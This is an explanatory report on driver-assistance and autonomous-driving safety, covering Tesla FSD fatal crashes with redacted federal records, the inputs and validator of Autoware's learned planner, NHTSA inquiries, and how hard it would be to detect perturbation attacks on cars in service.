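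*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two Teslas with driver assistance on were stationary in live traffic lanes when the crashes happened. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also raised the problem of redacted federal records. A car might stop in a traffic lane because of a falsely detected obstacle, a planning error, a mechanical fault or the driver's actions, and the public reports don't show which.

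### Learned planners and their safeguards

Autoware, an open-source driving system, includes a learned planner. Autoware Foundation's *Diffusion Planner for Autoware* (2026) lists the planner's inputs as the car's motion, tracked objects, traffic lights, a map and the route. The planner receives no camera images, so an image perturbation can only affect it by first changing one of these inputs. This makes failures easier to trace. A vehicle missing from the list of tracked objects indicates an error before planning, while a planned path that runs into a listed vehicle indicates an error in the planner.

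Autoware's planner follows the design of the Diffusion Planner, which performed poorly under persistent motion noise in *Shift & Drift*. Autoware's version may perform differently because the company TIER IV trained it on its own synthetic and real driving data. The latest release also lets users choose the number of refinement steps, so researchers could test how that number affects the planner's response to wrong object positions, though not to altered pixels.

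When users select the diffusion planner, Autoware also sends its path to a planning validator. The model's documentation doesn't explain what the validator checks or whether it uses separate sensor data, which it would need to detect a vehicle missing from the list of tracked objects. The documentation gives no figures for the planner's performance on other vehicles or in other places, and no evidence that any passenger service uses the planner.

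Less is public about how Tesla's system plans. NHTSA describes FSD as camera-based software that projects a path forward, but its documents don't establish whether a neural network chooses the path or whether a separate program checks it. NHTSA also asks for the training data and error counts of two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which implies that Tesla trained them on examples. FSD detects the road ahead only with cameras, so the same glare could affect both the path and the visibility warning.

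Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. NHTSA has asked for background on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Radar data could provide an independent check in glare or fog if processed separately.

The FSD investigation concentrates on warnings because the driver is the final safeguard. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. A warning to take over is no use without these controls, so a Cybercab has to handle poor visibility itself or with remote help. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens an audit of how Tesla certified these cars under federal safety standards, but the notice doesn't cover the planner or any checks on its path.

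### Deliberate attacks on cars in service

No public record appears to document a malicious perturbation attack on a car in public service. The physical attacks described above were all research experiments, and none of NHTSA's documents on FSD mentions an attacker.

This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but crash records are a poor way to find them. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility includes light sources that stop the system from recognising objects, so it would cover a lamp aimed at the camera as well as low sun. The July letter doesn't ask Tesla to look for signs of tampering. Investigators could probably recognise a patch or a strip of tape in the video or on the car. To find a change of a few brightness levels, they would need the exact images that reached the network, and compressed video might not preserve the change.
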